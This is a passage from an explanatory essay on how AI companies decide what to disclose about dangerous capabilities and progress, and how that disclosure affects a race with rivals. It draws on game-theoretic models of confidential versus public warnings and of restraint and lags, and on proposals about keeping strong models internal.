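In the numerical example, speeding up gains the rival 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, the rival loses 3 by speeding up, and another 3 because the danger is confirmed. So it should speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Of the laboratories with evidence of danger, 70% are advanced, so if the law made all of them publish that evidence, the rival would speed up every time.

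But laboratories can choose whether to warn. An advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival speeds up, and a less advanced one loses only 1, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory before subtracting the effort of preparing it, which varies between 0 and 12. If the rival always sped up after a warning, only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival wouldn't gain by speeding up. If the rival never sped up, 70% would come from advanced laboratories, and it would gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 61% of public warnings. At that rate, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

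Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival. A confidential warning protects slightly less than a public one, so it is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory will go public for the extra 0.25 only if it expects to lose no more than that from pursuit. Pursuit lowers its payoff by 3, so the rival can speed up after at most 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would use the confidential channel, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings.

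With the same numbers, public warnings rise slightly, from 4.2% to 4.9% of all projects, so the fall from 61% to 8% doesn't come from laboratories ceasing to give warnings. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

These percentages come from inputs Ding chose to illustrate the model, not from measurements. With other inputs, the rival would speed up after every warning or after none. The model is useful for its mechanism, in which a company that can warn defenders privately has less need to alarm its competitors.

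Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings in the model always reduce the risk of an accident, because the laboratory would suffer from an accident too and so wouldn't issue a warning that did more harm than good. But if a subsidy raises the value of a public warning from 4 to 7 and there is no confidential channel, the rival speeds up every time, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Good publicity is also an outside reward, so if Altman was right that Anthropic's announcement was partly marketing, the first result doesn't apply to it.

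The confidential channel in the model never leaks, which is optimistic. The Navier–Stokes effort began with a rumour that exaggerated what Alpöge and Buckmaster had done in unpublished work. A leaked warning could alarm a rival more than a careful public one. Confidential warnings also suit some dangers better than others. A company can fix a flaw in its own software before the public hears of it, but a weakness in widely used cryptography eventually requires a public announcement.

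### Being open about some things and not others

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what AI developers should share. He thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. Openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could bring competitors closer together around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that slowed it down or made its system less capable.

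His categories are useful but hard to keep apart. Evidence that a model can break into computers is both a safety finding and a description of the model's capabilities. The evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report bears on how fast AI is becoming able to improve itself, which the public has good reason to want to know. It might also help a competitor achieve the same.

On capabilities, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, supports the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's. In one version of their model, two firms hold themselves to the pace of safety research, but each sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, when the other deploys its internal model. Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of an unrestrained firm and the lag is six months. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months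 of full-speed work. It keeps that lead even if the other firm starts racing as soon as it finds out.

Whether this temptation breaks the restraint depends on the risk of disaster. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when the risk is low, firms can't sustain joint restraint at any lag, and when it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag. In between, restraint lasts only if the lag is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the lag. In their other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, they find that if firms learn too slowly that a competitor has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

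Bostrom and the two economists disagree less than it seems, because they have different leaders in mind. A leader should hide its capabilities if it would use its lead to be cautious and its rivals would race regardless. But when two firms would both slow down if each could see the other doing so, they should reveal their capabilities. AI companies say they are in this second situation. If so, the most useful thing for them to publish is how fast they are moving, which they can do without showing competitors how to move faster. METR's report came close to this by disclosing Anthropic's approximate pace and leaving out most of the evidence behind it. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want to check that figure, and the omissions make that difficult.

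### Strong models that stay inside

Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Her report for Axios draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

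Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation, but a lab can still reveal what the model can do. Anthropic publicized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased version of Claude had helped produce, and OpenAI published hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model. Such results show rivals what is feasible and may alarm them, while outside researchers who might have found the model's faults can't test it.

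An internal model can also be dangerous. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that tests just before release are inadequate for managing risk because they treat AI like a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the customer. Someone could steal a powerful model that a company has never sold, or an insider could misuse it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

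In November 2026, Brinton proposed a more radical rule in *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Companies would be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. From a chart in METR's report, he calculated that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on an index of capability. He thinks this hidden gap makes the companies less transparent and intensifies the race unnecessarily. He believes the rule wouldn't be enough to slow AI to a safe pace, but that it would be clear, would not badly hurt the companies' income and would let the United States stay ahead of China.

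The rule would make progress easier to see. A company could no longer use a secret model to build a better one, so the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model would almost disappear for the AI models that matter most. But competitors would also see each advance as soon as the company could use it, and could begin distilling it at once. A company that needed a new model for its research would be under pressure to release it before it was safe. Companies might instead hold models back from both the public and their own researchers, which is presumably what Brinton hopes for. Which effect would be stronger depends on how strictly somebody checks the models before release, so Brinton needs to say how strict those checks would be.

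### When rivals assume the worst

A rival that can't see a leader's progress has to guess, and an argument that economists call *unravelling* suggests that it should guess high. Suppose everyone knows that a company has a hidden lead of 0, 6 or 12 months, each equally likely. A rival that hears nothing expects a lead of 6 months. If the company wants its rival to relax and has no hidden lead, it should prove this, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator look. Silence then means a lead of 6 or 12 months, so the rival expects 9, and a company with a 6-month lead should prove its position too. That leaves only a company with a 12-month lead with any reason to stay silent, so the rival should take silence to mean 12 months.

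AI companies don't behave quite like this, because rivals are not their only audience. A company that wants to attract investors and staff may prefer people to believe that its hidden models are astonishing. Its rivals then can't rely on either its silence or its boasting to judge how good those models are.

The formula can be used to calculate how much the rival's suspicion shortens the lead. In the original example, the rival works twice as fast once it has seen the success, and a year of unnoticed silence gives a lead of 30 months. If the rival instead grows suspicious and works 1.25 times as fast during that year, it completes 15 months' worth of work instead of 12, and the lead falls to 28.5 months. That is still longer than the 24 months that follow an immediate display. Silence gives a shorter lead than an immediate display only if suspicion makes the rival work more than twice as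 fast, which is faster than it would work after seeing the success. That is unlikely, because suspicion doesn't help the rival with the work itself.

Most suspicions probably fall well short of that threshold. Flerov's did, since the Soviet government spent little on the bomb for three years after his letter. But the threshold concerns only the length of the lead, and suspicion can hurt the leader badly in other ways. After Sputnik, the United States built a large missile force partly because it feared a missile gap that did not exist, and the Soviet Union then had to race against it.
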